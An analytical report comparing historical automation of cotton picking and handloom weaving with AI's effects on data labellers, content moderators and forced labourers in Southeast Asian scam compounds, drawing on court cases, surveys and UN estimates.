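Economic historians disagree about whether machines or higher wages outside farming did more to reduce hand picking of cotton. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed most of the fall to higher wages. Donald Holley later used the same approach with different data and found a more even split. Grove and Heinicke, in a study of twelve states covering 1949 to 1964, concluded that machines mattered more.

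| Estimate | Cheaper machines | Higher wages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev | 21% | 79% |
| Holley | 40% | 60% |
| Grove and Heinicke, three of four versions | 47–65% | 4% or less |
| Grove and Heinicke, remaining version | 10% | 26% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Peterson and Kislev, like Holley, divided the combined effect of two causes into a share for each, whereas Grove and Heinicke estimated how much of the whole decline each cause explained. Grove and Heinicke also included cotton prices and the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid farmers to take land out of cotton. Hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual in the four years the programme operated.

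The version in which machines have a small effect uses Peterson and Kislev's assumption that a larger crop per acre made more people want to pick but did not make growers want to hire more pickers. That is hard to believe, since a larger crop takes more picking. The 31% fall in the inflation-adjusted rate for picking 100 pounds between 1949 and 1964 also supports Grove and Heinicke. If better jobs had been the main reason pickers left, growers should have had to pay more to keep them.

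Faster picking could have made up for a lower rate per pound, but *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) reports that picking speeds rose only slightly in Arizona and that growers in the Delta complained of slower work. The disagreement is also partly about dates. Peterson and Kislev's data begin in 1930 and include the war, when factory jobs clearly drew people away. Wright, the economic historian who doubted the importance of Whitney's gin, described workers as pulled away in the 1940s and pushed out in the 1950s, which fits most of this evidence.

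The mechanical cotton picker accounts for only part of the migration to northern cities, which began long before the machine came into use. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the picker.

The cotton picker probably did more to change how the South controlled labour. Planters could not predict when the harvest would begin or how many people it would need, so they kept sharecropping families on the land all year. Segregation laws and the threat of lynching made it dangerous for Black families to bargain. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern politicians had blocked federal welfare programmes to keep workers dependent on planters, and dropped their opposition once machines had replaced the workers. Grove and Heinicke suggest that mechanisation weakened resistance to civil rights laws for the same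 reason. There were other causes too. Farm subsidies in the 1930s had already led planters to dismiss tenants, and the Second World War had given many others the chance to leave.

### How long the manual work lasted, and who paid when it ended

Cheap spinning created more work for weavers, and cheap ginning and spinning created more work for pickers. Once machines could weave and pick, growing demand for cloth and cotton no longer protected their jobs. Between 1949 and 1964, American cotton yields per acre rose by 81%, yet the amount of cotton picked by hand in twelve states fell by about 9% a year.

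Automating one step can increase manual work elsewhere. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s. Power looms removed manual work in Lancashire, but they also made cloth cheaper, which probably added to the demand for raw cotton and for the forced labour of the enslaved people in the American South who picked much of it.

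The number of handloom weavers kept growing for about fifty years after the first spinning machines of the 1770s, but their high earnings lasted only about twenty years. Someone who took up the loom at 15 in 1800 would have been 35 when earnings had fallen below half their 1806 level, and 65 when only a sixth as many handloom weavers remained as in 1820. Cotton picking remained manual for 155 years after Whitney built the gin. War and a change in the law ended slavery 83 years before the first commercial mechanical picker, so automation did not free the people whom the cotton boom had harmed most.

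Those who lost their work got little help. Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage, and most of them could neither vote nor legally bargain as a group. In the United States, Mae Bertha Carter, a former farm worker, recalled the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". The federal government paid for much of the research that mechanised cotton but offered displaced pickers almost no assistance. It later helped workers who lost jobs to foreign trade.

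Matthews argues that the feared calamity never came because so many workers had left before the machines arrived. This is true of those who found wartime factory jobs, but Grove and Heinicke's results suggest that many later workers left because growers no longer needed them. Losing exhausting, badly paid work helped only those who could find something better. Some workers stayed, and parts of the old cotton belt remain among the poorest rural areas in the country.

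### Forecasts and outcomes

In May 1823 handloom weavers from Stockport, near Manchester, petitioned Parliament. Hansard records their complaint that improved machinery threatened to leave a large population with no means of support. They were right about their own trade. An MP named Philips replied that wages were highest where employers used machinery, and by then factory workers earned more than handloom weavers. But weavers who could not get factory jobs did not benefit from those higher wages.

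Ricardo said in the same debate that machinery could harm the working classes in general, though he opposed any law against it because foreign competitors would keep using it. His revised forecast was much better than his 1819 forecast. Average British wages, adjusted for inflation, hardly rose until the 1820s or 1830s and then began to grow steadily, broadly as his chapter had suggested. But he gave no date for the recovery, and economists still disagree about how much prices changed in those years.

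The newspapers of 1935 correctly predicted that machines would replace pickers, but they expected it too soon. Commercial production of the machines was still 13 years away, and growers in the Southeast picked almost all their cotton by hand throughout the 1950s. Later experts greatly underestimated how fast mechanisation would spread between 1950 and 1955. At congressional hearings near the end of the Second World War, the cotton industry had worried about having too few workers, but within a few years demand for pickers was falling faster than the supply.

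### What the two cases imply for AI

If AI increases the amount of bad work by leaving people one unpleasant step, a more capable system may later automate that step too, but only if someone has a reason to build or buy it. Ricardo wrote that "machinery and labour are in constant competition" and that employers often cannot use a machine until wages rise. In the 1930s, southern pickers were paid so little that even a working machine would have had difficulty competing on cost. Low pay and coercion can therefore prolong bad work, because they make replacing the workers less profitable.

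General-purpose AI could shorten these phases. Weaving and picking each needed its own machine, whereas one AI system can learn many kinds of office work. Physical tasks may still need special equipment. The same generality would also leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the economist Anton Korinek warns that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave people few distinctive economic roles. Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that there would be "no demand for labor" if machinery could do all the work.

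Simon Johnson and David Autor are more hopeful in the same article. They think AI could let people without long training do more expert work, as when an AI tool helped health workers with no lung ultrasound experience produce usable scans. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, British workers gained more after about 1850, when railways and new industries created new kinds of jobs and workers won votes and stronger unions, but that was too late for most handloom weavers.

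An assessor should therefore not treat future automation as a remedy for harm that a system causes now. Relying on the developer to support displaced workers later is also risky. The Rusts promised to use their profits for this, but International Harvester, which made no such promise, sold far more machines.

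## Data labelling and content moderation for AI

Mechanical cotton pickers needed drivers and mechanics, but far fewer than the number of workers the machines replaced. AI systems instead need people to label training examples, rate the systems' answers and review material that software cannot reliably judge. Much of this work is badly paid and some of it injures the workers, but nobody has counted them well enough to say whether AI has increased their number.

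### What the workers do

A system that recognises pedestrians learns from pictures in which somebody has outlined each pedestrian. This work, called data labelling or annotation, also includes transcribing speech and marking whether a sentence sounds angry. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs behind many advances of the 2010s, researchers hired about 49,000 people in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

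A chatbot first learns from a vast amount of text that nobody has labelled by hand. People then write examples of good answers for it to imitate. Next, the chatbot produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. Other workers try to provoke false or harmful answers before and after release. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that some supposedly automatic products also rely on hidden staff, such as the workers in India who helped run the checkout at Amazon's self-service shops.

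Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break the rules. Software removes some posts automatically and sends others to moderators, who also review posts that users report. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* notes that companies use the moderators' decisions to train detection software, so moderators are also labellers.

Robot developers want video of everyday tasks filmed from the worker's point of view. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes an Indian housewife who wears a smartphone strapped to her head while she slices mangoes. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras on the job, and AI companies buy the footage. A tailor in Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace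 them* (2026) had been told that a robot might one day do her job. She said this did not feel okay, but she was being paid.

### How many workers, where, and for how much

The most quoted figure for the size of this workforce is wrong. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* attributes to the World Bank an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers", but the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* put the number of online gig workers of all kinds at 154 to 435 million. The lower number counts people registered on platforms, and the higher one comes from a web survey in 17 countries. Both include people who work less than ten hours a week. Casilli (2023) points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that they also cover freelancing as well as small tasks, so a freelance translator or designer would be counted.

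Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), commissioned by the large labelling company Scale AI, estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from data annotation in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. The 200,000 figure allows for people who use several platforms, but it includes anyone who earned something, so it is not a count of jobs. No comparable global figure exists. For content moderators, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives an estimate of 100,000 outsourced workers worldwide. In 2014, a former security chief of MySpace put the number of moderators at well over 100,000. Both estimates are too rough to show a trend.

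GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, names India, the Philippines and Kenya as centres of low-paid data labelling and content moderation. Most workers are aged 20 to 35, and many have degrees but cannot find other suitable work. Some work for online platforms as independent contractors. Others have short contracts with outsourcing firms. In Kenya, such firms have timed contracts to expire before workers qualify for regular benefits.

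The table gives reported pay rates. Two of the robot-training rates come from Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*, on the recruiting company Micro1, and from Fortune (2024).

| Work | Place | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid data work | Global South | $1.50–2 an hour in some cases | GIZ |
| Data work of all kinds | United States | $15 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
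| Filming chores | India | Just over $2 per hour of video | Dawn |
| Filming chores for Micro1 | Over 50 countries | About $15 an hour | Humanoid Guide |
| Wearing a motion-capture suit for Tesla | United States | Up to $48 an hour | Fortune |

Even $1.50 an hour exceeds Nairobi's legal minimum for a general labourer, which is less than $1, but Kenyan pay is low compared with what the same companies pay elsewhere. GIZ reports that workers in the United States earned about $15 an hour for tasks supporting ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2.

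Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. The American median comes from a 2025 survey of 160 workers, who were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour. The union found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Oxford Economics reports, in a study funded by a labelling company, that 91% of the annotators it surveyed valued the flexibility. The two findings are compatible, since many of the union's respondents also wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved.

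### Psychological injury

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, had assessed 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya and diagnosed more than 140 with post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagnoses are serious evidence that these people were ill, but weaker evidence of how often the job causes illness, because the moderators were suing their former employers, had volunteered for the assessment and were not compared with anyone else. Some also had ties to the wars they saw on screen. Hellerstein describes a moderator who came across friends' faces within weeks of starting.

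In 2024, Ruth Spence and co-authors published a survey of 213 moderators that gives more direct evidence about the cause. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing what happened to others. Support from colleagues weakened the link. A survey at one point in time can't rule out other differences between the jobs, but one would expect harm to increase with exposure if the material caused it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing.

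The pace of the work probably adds to the harm. According to GIZ, moderators often have only seconds for each item, must get 98% or 99% of decisions right, and can lose bonuses that make up more than half of their pay.

Labellers can face similar material. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told AFP (2025) that workers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them for an AI system, with no mental health support. Most labelling does not involve such material, and someone who draws boxes around cars all day may be badly paid without being in danger.

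### The Kenyan court cases

Meta outsourced Facebook moderation for much of Africa to Sama, a firm in Nairobi. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued both companies, alleging human trafficking, inadequate mental health care and union busting. Motaung says he was paid about $2.20 an hour and that the job advertisements did not warn applicants about what they would see.

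Meta ended the arrangement in January 2023. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that more than 200 people lost their jobs and many were left without work permits. More than 180 moderators then sued over their dismissal. They allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. AP puts their claim at $1.6 billion.

Sama called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. All three companies deny the moderators' claims and say that workplace professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. Meta also argues that it never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it. The courts have so far rejected the jurisdiction argument, most recently on appeal in September 2024. Settlement talks failed in 2023.

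Four years after the first suit, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February, then on 22 April ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. The court had not yet set a hearing date.

Thirty former Sama workers began a new case in 2026, seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Sama and Meta, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). Their work included labelling video from Meta's smart glasses. One worker says that everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, that the job description had not mentioned this, and that after he protested he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign.

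### Is any of this work coerced?

Work is coerced only if someone obtains it by force or threat. Low pay, trauma and fear of losing a job are not enough, although some of the claimants describe their work as forced labour. The claims about recruitment are stronger. If someone moves to another country for a job, learns only there what it involves and would lose the right to stay by quitting, their alternatives are very poor. The confidentiality agreements restrict what workers may say but don't prevent them from quitting. If the court accepts the trafficking claim, it will probably be because of how the moderators were recruited and what they would have lost by leaving. The cases of workers trafficked into online scam compounds are much clearer.

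Finland has used prisoners as labellers. In 2019 the company Vainu arranged for fewer than 100 inmates of two prisons to label Finnish news articles about businesses. In 2023 Wired described women in a prison at Hämeenlinna who answered questions about short texts for Metroc, a search engine for construction companies. They worked three-hour shifts for €1.54 an hour, the same rate as for other prison work.

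The companies turned to prisons because few Finnish speakers will do such tasks at the rates paid on global platforms. This resembles the cases in which employers facing a shortage of labour found workers who could not leave. But the texts were harmless, and the prisoners could choose other activities, although their choice was limited because Finnish law requires them to take part in work, education or some other activity. The International Labour Organization accepts prison work for private companies only if prisoners freely consent and conditions are close to those of ordinary employment. The pay of €1.54 an hour makes it doubtful that the second condition was met. The scheme was small, and claims about prison labelling elsewhere would need separate evidence.

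### Has automation increased this work?

Data labelling is mostly new work. Nobody was paid to outline pedestrians in images before people tried to build self-driving cars, for example. The growth of labelling adds low-status work to the economy, but it is not a rebound in work that AI was supposed to reduce.

Labelling work also grows differently from cotton picking. Every extra pound of lint needed more picked cotton, but AI use can increase a hundredfold without more labelling, because one set of labels can serve a model that millions of people use. Demand for labels rises when developers build systems for new tasks or languages, or when the world changes and an old system starts to make mistakes.

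Oxford Economics expects the American annotation market to grow almost fourfold between 2024 and 2030, from $2.7–5.0 billion to $10.3–19.0 billion. This is a forecast of spending, which can grow while hours of work fall. A million dollars buys 500,000 hours of work at $2 an hour but only 20,000 at $50. If spending quadrupled and all of it moved from $2 work to $50 work, hours would fall by 84%.

Some data labelling work is moving from general annotators to specialists, and the people who lose the old jobs seldom get the new ones. AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, a newsletter, reports that Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI, pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 each, including those who work only a little. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists.

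AI can also do some of the labelling. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and co-authors found that ChatGPT labelled political texts more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, replaces human ratings of harmful answers with a model's own judgements, which spares people from reading some of the worst text. GIZ says that people must still check synthetic data (data that AI generates), but checking a sample takes less work than labelling everything. Oxford Economics doubts that such data can replace human work, partly because the best systems at the time scored only about 37% on a very hard exam, though that argument weakens as models improve.

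Moderation is closer to a true test of reversal, because companies did expect software to take it over. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI might handle the nuances of harmful language within five to ten years. Suppose people review 100,000 reported posts a day, and the platform then installs software that scans every post and flags a million a day. If the software settles 95% of the flagged posts without human review, people review 50,000 and their work halves. If it settles only 80%, they review 200,000 and their work doubles.

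Facebook's early experience looked like the second case. Of the hate speech the company removed in late 2017, its software found about 24% before any user reported it. By mid-2020 that share had risen to about 95%. Over roughly the same period, the number of reviewers rose from 4,500 to 15,000. Automation did not reduce the work, but it may not have caused the increase, since Facebook was also under heavy political pressure to remove more and was expanding in many languages.

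Since then some large platforms have cut staff. In 2025 a contractor in Barcelona dismissed about 2,000 people after losing Meta's moderation work, and TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk while relying more on AI. Not every cut saves labour. Meta also relaxed its rules in 2025, and Gathimba (2026) notes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the company decided to drop its American fact-checkers. If a platform leaves more harmful posts online, its users see material that moderators used to review. Other jobs have moved, including to Ghana, where moderators for Meta have made similar complaints. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, which Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) attributes to the loss of a contract rather than to automation.

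AI also produces new material to review. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine suspected images of child abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. For those analysts, this is a large increase in extremely harmful work. The number of videos is tiny compared with the volume of posts on a social network, and nobody has published figures on how many hours of moderation AI-generated posts require.

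The evidence does not establish a backfire. AI created a large amount of labelling work, much of it badly paid, and moderation work grew alongside automation until about 2020. Cheaper AI labelling and the platforms' cuts now tend to reduce the amount of human work, at least for routine tasks. The work of training robots is growing, but it may not last long if the robots learn to do the work.

### Who saw it coming

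Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 with the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence", a reference to people doing tasks that computers could not. In 2009 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned of digital sweatshops. In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Aniket Kittur and co-authors expected crowds to help train AI and feared that splitting jobs into small tasks would replace skilled work with unskilled work. They asked whether they would want their own children to work in such a system.

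Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri made the most precise forecast. In *Ghost Work* (2019) they argued that each advance in automation creates new tasks for people, later automates them and then creates others. The move from labelling photographs to ranking answers and then to filming chores fits this well. The Berkman Klein Center's *The AI gig economy is coming for you* (2019) quotes Gray as saying that the economy had come to be built around contingent workers. These writers foresaw the direction of the change, and Gray and Suri also foresaw its pattern over time, but none of them gave a usable estimate of its size.

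The danger to moderators was also foreseeable from public reports when Sama recruited moderators for Facebook in 2019. Wired described the trauma of moderators in the Philippines in 2014, and two Microsoft employees who had reviewed images of abuse sued the company in 2016.

Developers mentioned labellers before some of the best-known exposés. OpenAI's March 2022 paper on InstructGPT described about 40 contractors who had rated answers, and reported that most thought their pay fair. That August, an Anthropic study of people hired to provoke harmful answers discussed their well-being. But the public learned from TIME in January 2023 that Kenyans employed by Sama had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI said in its safety document for GPT-4 that its annotators could refuse unpleasant tasks. The early papers each covered the workers in one project, and did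 not address how many more people such systems would need or under what conditions they would work.

### What the workers want

In his lawsuit, Motaung asks for mental health care in Kenya comparable to what Facebook's moderators get in other countries. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. The Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, planned a code of conduct for labelling platforms in 2025. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want data workers to be able to organise without breaching confidentiality agreements.

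Kenya has no law on data annotation. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports the organisation's complaint that workers can pursue only a contractor, not the company that benefits. The government has reasons to hesitate. Gathimba writes that it is eager for outsourcing jobs and has effectively sided with Meta, and Meta has already moved work away from Nairobi twice.

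## AI and forced labour in online scam compounds

The clearest examples of coerced labour in a business that uses AI come from Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where criminal gangs hold people in guarded compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. Most of the work is writing messages, and the gangs have adopted AI to help with it. They already controlled captive workers when this labour-saving technology became available, as cotton planters did when the gin was introduced. AI could let the gangs do without captives or make captives more profitable to hold.

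### How the compounds recruit and hold people

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws mainly on interviews with 19 survivors, along with testimony from dozens of others. Many had accepted what looked like ordinary jobs abroad, in restaurants, sales or computer programming. Nearly three quarters of the 19 had heard of the job through someone they trusted. Some of these friends and relatives believed the offer was real, but others knew it was false. Some compounds promised workers money or release for bringing in new people.

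Inside the compounds, survivors found locked gates and armed guards, and managers confiscated most people's passports. Survivors described working 16 to 19 hours a day. Managers beat people who missed their targets or broke rules, locked them in dark rooms or sold them to other compounds. Most survivors received some wages, but none got the full salary they were promised. Some had to pay $3,000 or more to leave, and gangs demanded ransoms of up to $100,000 from families.

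Some recruits knew the job involved fraud, but most of them did not expect captivity or violence. OHCHR counts people as victims of trafficking if gangs deceived or threatened them into the work, even if they agreed to it at first. The 19 survivors had all got out of the compounds and were willing to talk, so percentages based on them are only a rough guide to the whole workforce.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes scam work based on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In a typical romance scam, a worker contacts a stranger and builds trust over weeks or months. A senior staff member then takes over and persuades the victim to invest in a fake scheme. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on making contact and building trust. The study's abstract gives this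 figure for scam labour in general, but it comes from that single division.

### Estimates of the workforce and the losses

The table compares UN estimates reported by UN Geneva (*Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*), OHCHR, The Straits Times (*UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging*, 2026), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) and Koroleva (*UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*, 2026).

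| Published | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least 120,000 in Myanmar, about 100,000 in Cambodia | People who may be working under force |
| February 2026 | At least 300,000 | All scam workers, willing or not |
| July 2026 | Up to 300,000 | All workers at scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos |
| October 2024 | $18–37 billion | Losses in East and South-East Asia in 2023 |
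| July 2026 | $88.3–114.1 billion | Losses in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand in 2025 |

The workforce figures do not show a trend, because the 2023 estimate counts people who may be captives, while the later ones count everyone. Of the two 2026 estimates, one gives 300,000 as a minimum and the other gives it as a maximum. All the estimates depend on indirect evidence, such as testimony and reports from the ground, because the compounds are closed to outsiders and authorities often fail to interview the people they release.

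Online scam losses have clearly grown. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that they at least tripled in two years, though some of the increase may reflect the wider area covered in 2025. These totals include scams run from outside the compounds and leave out victims elsewhere, such as in the United States, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people the compounds hold.

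The number of countries that workers come from also seems to have grown. The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025) put it at 56 in April 2025, and UNODC counted at least 80 in July 2026. But Interpol, the international police organisation, had already mapped victims from 66 countries by March 2025 (UN Geneva, 2026), ten more than The Star's figure for the following month. A running total of countries also can't fall, even if recruitment does.

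### What AI does in the compounds

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Gangs also used AI to alter faces in short video calls, and UN News (2026) reports the use of cloned voices.

AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* describes how AI changed the work of one captive, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to Myanmar. He used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people in a typical shift, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries within a month. Without translation software, one person could not have written to so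 many of them.

AI can also make it easier to find and control captives. AP found that some of the software monitored the workers who used it. OHCHR reports evidence that traffickers use AI to search social media for people who seem short of money or work, and that translation lets them recruit in more countries.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was an AI system. The volunteers trusted the AI more. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% (ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (four people) for the human. The test shows that AI could keep up such a relationship for a week, but not that it is better than an experienced scammer, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

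### Two opposite predictions

AI might replace the captives because it can hold the conversations without guards, food or a dormitory, and without a building full of people for the police to raid. If 87% of a division's staff spend their time on conversations, automating that work would remove the need for most of the captives.

AI may lead gangs to hold more captives because each captive could bring in more money. If AI doubles the number of conversations a captive can hold, an additional captive becomes more valuable to the gang as long as the money from each extra conversation falls by less than half. Translation makes a larger fall less likely because it lets gangs target people in countries they could not reach before. But people may learn to recognise the scams and banks may block more payments, which would reduce the money from each conversation.

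The final stage could also limit expansion. In the division of 300, about 261 people held conversations and 39 did everything else. If AI doubled the output of the 261 but the senior staff could not handle any more victims, the gang would need only about 130 of them. If the gang could find twice as many senior staff, it could keep all 261 and steal twice as much. The effect on captives therefore depends partly on how easily gangs can recruit skilled criminals, who usually work for pay.

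The gangs seem to have more to gain from growth than from cutting labour costs. OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, is worth $43.8 billion a year. Divided among 300,000 workers, that is about $146,000 each. One Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract to make $200,000 in 18 months, or about $133,000 a year. One figure is an average and the other a target, so an additional worker may bring in much less, but both are far above the likely cost of holding someone captive.

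Giving captives AI software can also delay their replacement by full automation. Suppose a captive costs a gang $600 a month and holds 100 conversations, or $6 for each. Software that costs $1 per conversation lets the captive hold 300, so the cost of each falls to $3. A fully automatic system at $4 per conversation would cost less than a captive working without the software, but more than one using it.

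Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that captives still cost less than AI, and the researchers received no reports of gangs fully automating the trust-building stage. This may change quickly, since the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

Even if AI fully automated the scam conversations, gangs might not free the people they now force to conduct them. Gangs also profit from ransoms and forced prostitution, and they have made captives open bank accounts for moving stolen money.

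### Recruitment and locations in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests that AI is not yet replacing captives on a large scale, since gangs would then probably be recruiting fewer people for routine work. In July 2026, the UN migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the compounds, according to The Straits Times. Cyber Scam Monitor's *Site BM28* (2026) found advertisements from May 2026 for people to work in a building in Poipet, Cambodia, making first contact with victims, which is one of the easiest stages to automate.

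The gangs also still recruit people with particular skills. Koroleva reports that UNODC found advertisements for speakers of nine European languages, including Polish, Dutch and Norwegian. The gangs evidently still need them despite translation software, perhaps because they speak to victims by phone or video. In *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, Le (2026) describes advertisements for a "real model", probably to appear in video calls. One offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a job in Pakistan. Some of the work that AI cannot yet do well may therefore go to paid staff rather than captives.

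OHCHR found that recruiters no longer focus on educated people who speak several languages. Of the 19 survivors, 58% had a degree, but about a quarter had not gone beyond secondary school. One expert had met many survivors who did not know how to use a phone. AI that writes fluent messages could make such recruits more useful to a gang. But war in Myanmar and unemployment elsewhere have also made poor people easier to recruit.

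In November 2026, Le reported that willing applicants seemed to be filling more of the jobs and trafficking victims fewer. This appears to contradict the UN migration agency, perhaps because the two see different parts of the workforce. Le's sources study job advertisements and CVs on the messaging service Telegram, where willing workers look for jobs, while the agency's work includes helping victims. Some willing applicants also have few alternatives. Cambodia's crackdown left thousands of former scam workers without money or papers, and some considered going back to the work.

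The compounds have not disappeared. AP reports satellite evidence of at least 25 new ones in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. In June 2026, Amnesty International said that dozens of suspected compounds were still operating in Cambodia (Reuters, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). Cambodia's government announced in August that none remained, but Le found that recruitment for scam jobs there continued on Telegram afterwards.

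On balance, this evidence fits continued or growing use of people better than their replacement by AI. It does not show that AI caused the growth, because the gangs were also responding to raids.

### Separating AI from raids and relocation

In February 2025, operations along the border between Thailand and Myanmar freed about 7,000 people from scam compounds in just over two weeks. Thailand cut power and internet to the compounds. The Japan Times (2025) reports that within weeks, building work had resumed at several of them and satellite dishes had begun to appear on their roofs. Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025. Late that year, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and Frontline found that thousands of workers from the compound had scattered to other scam companies.

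Raids can increase trafficking without increasing the number of captives. If a compound of 1,000 people loses 300 in a raid and replaces them, there are 300 new victims but the compound is no larger. OHCHR reports that gangs replace released workers quickly. Some of the rise in trafficking in 2026 could therefore have come from the crackdowns rather than from AI.

Raids and border controls also explain much of the move to new countries. In October 2026, police in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners with running romance scams from a hotel, using equipment brought from Cambodia. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners on suspicion of cybercrime in the first months of the year. Researchers and officials there blamed gangs leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for Sri Lanka's easier visas and weak enforcement. Interpol had drawn attention to the industry's spread in June 2025.

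It is less clear why many new sites are smaller. A group in a hotel is less visible than a walled compound, but AI could also let a smaller group do the same amount of work. Le's sources mention a third reason, that a new group can now buy many criminal services it once had to provide for itself. Raids may also give gangs a reason to automate, because they make it riskier to hold large numbers of captives.

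### Evidence that would settle the question

Each worker brings in more money under both predictions, so higher takings per worker would not show which is right. The measures in the table would be more useful, especially in places without recent raids.

| Measure | If AI replaces captives | If AI expands their use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people held | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Price that gangs pay for a captive | Falls | Rises |
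| Advertisements for routine chat work | Become rare | Continue or increase |
| Share of staff who hold conversations | Falls well below 87% | Stays high |

Prices could be especially informative, as they were for American slavery, where the price of enslaved people rose even as their number grew. An earlier analysis by the news outlet VOD found 125 advertisements that appeared to offer trafficked people for sale, some for about $2,000, but VOD could not tell how many of these people had agreed to be smuggled abroad for scam work. Nobody has published comparable figures for later years.

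Job advertisements are easier to collect, and Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, has examined 4,991 that appeared on Telegram between 2023 and 2026. But gangs can move to private channels when police start watching, and captives recruited by a friend or relative may never have seen a public advertisement. It is also unknown what share of the workforce is captive, how that share differs between tasks, and how much of the total loss comes from compounds that use AI heavily. Staff lists seized in raids could answer some of these questions if investigators compared similar teams before and after they adopted AI.

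### Forecasts on record

In October 2024 UNODC called generative AI a "powerful force multiplier" for criminal groups. This description implies more fraud, which is consistent with the higher losses of 2025, but it does not indicate whether the gangs would need more or fewer captives.

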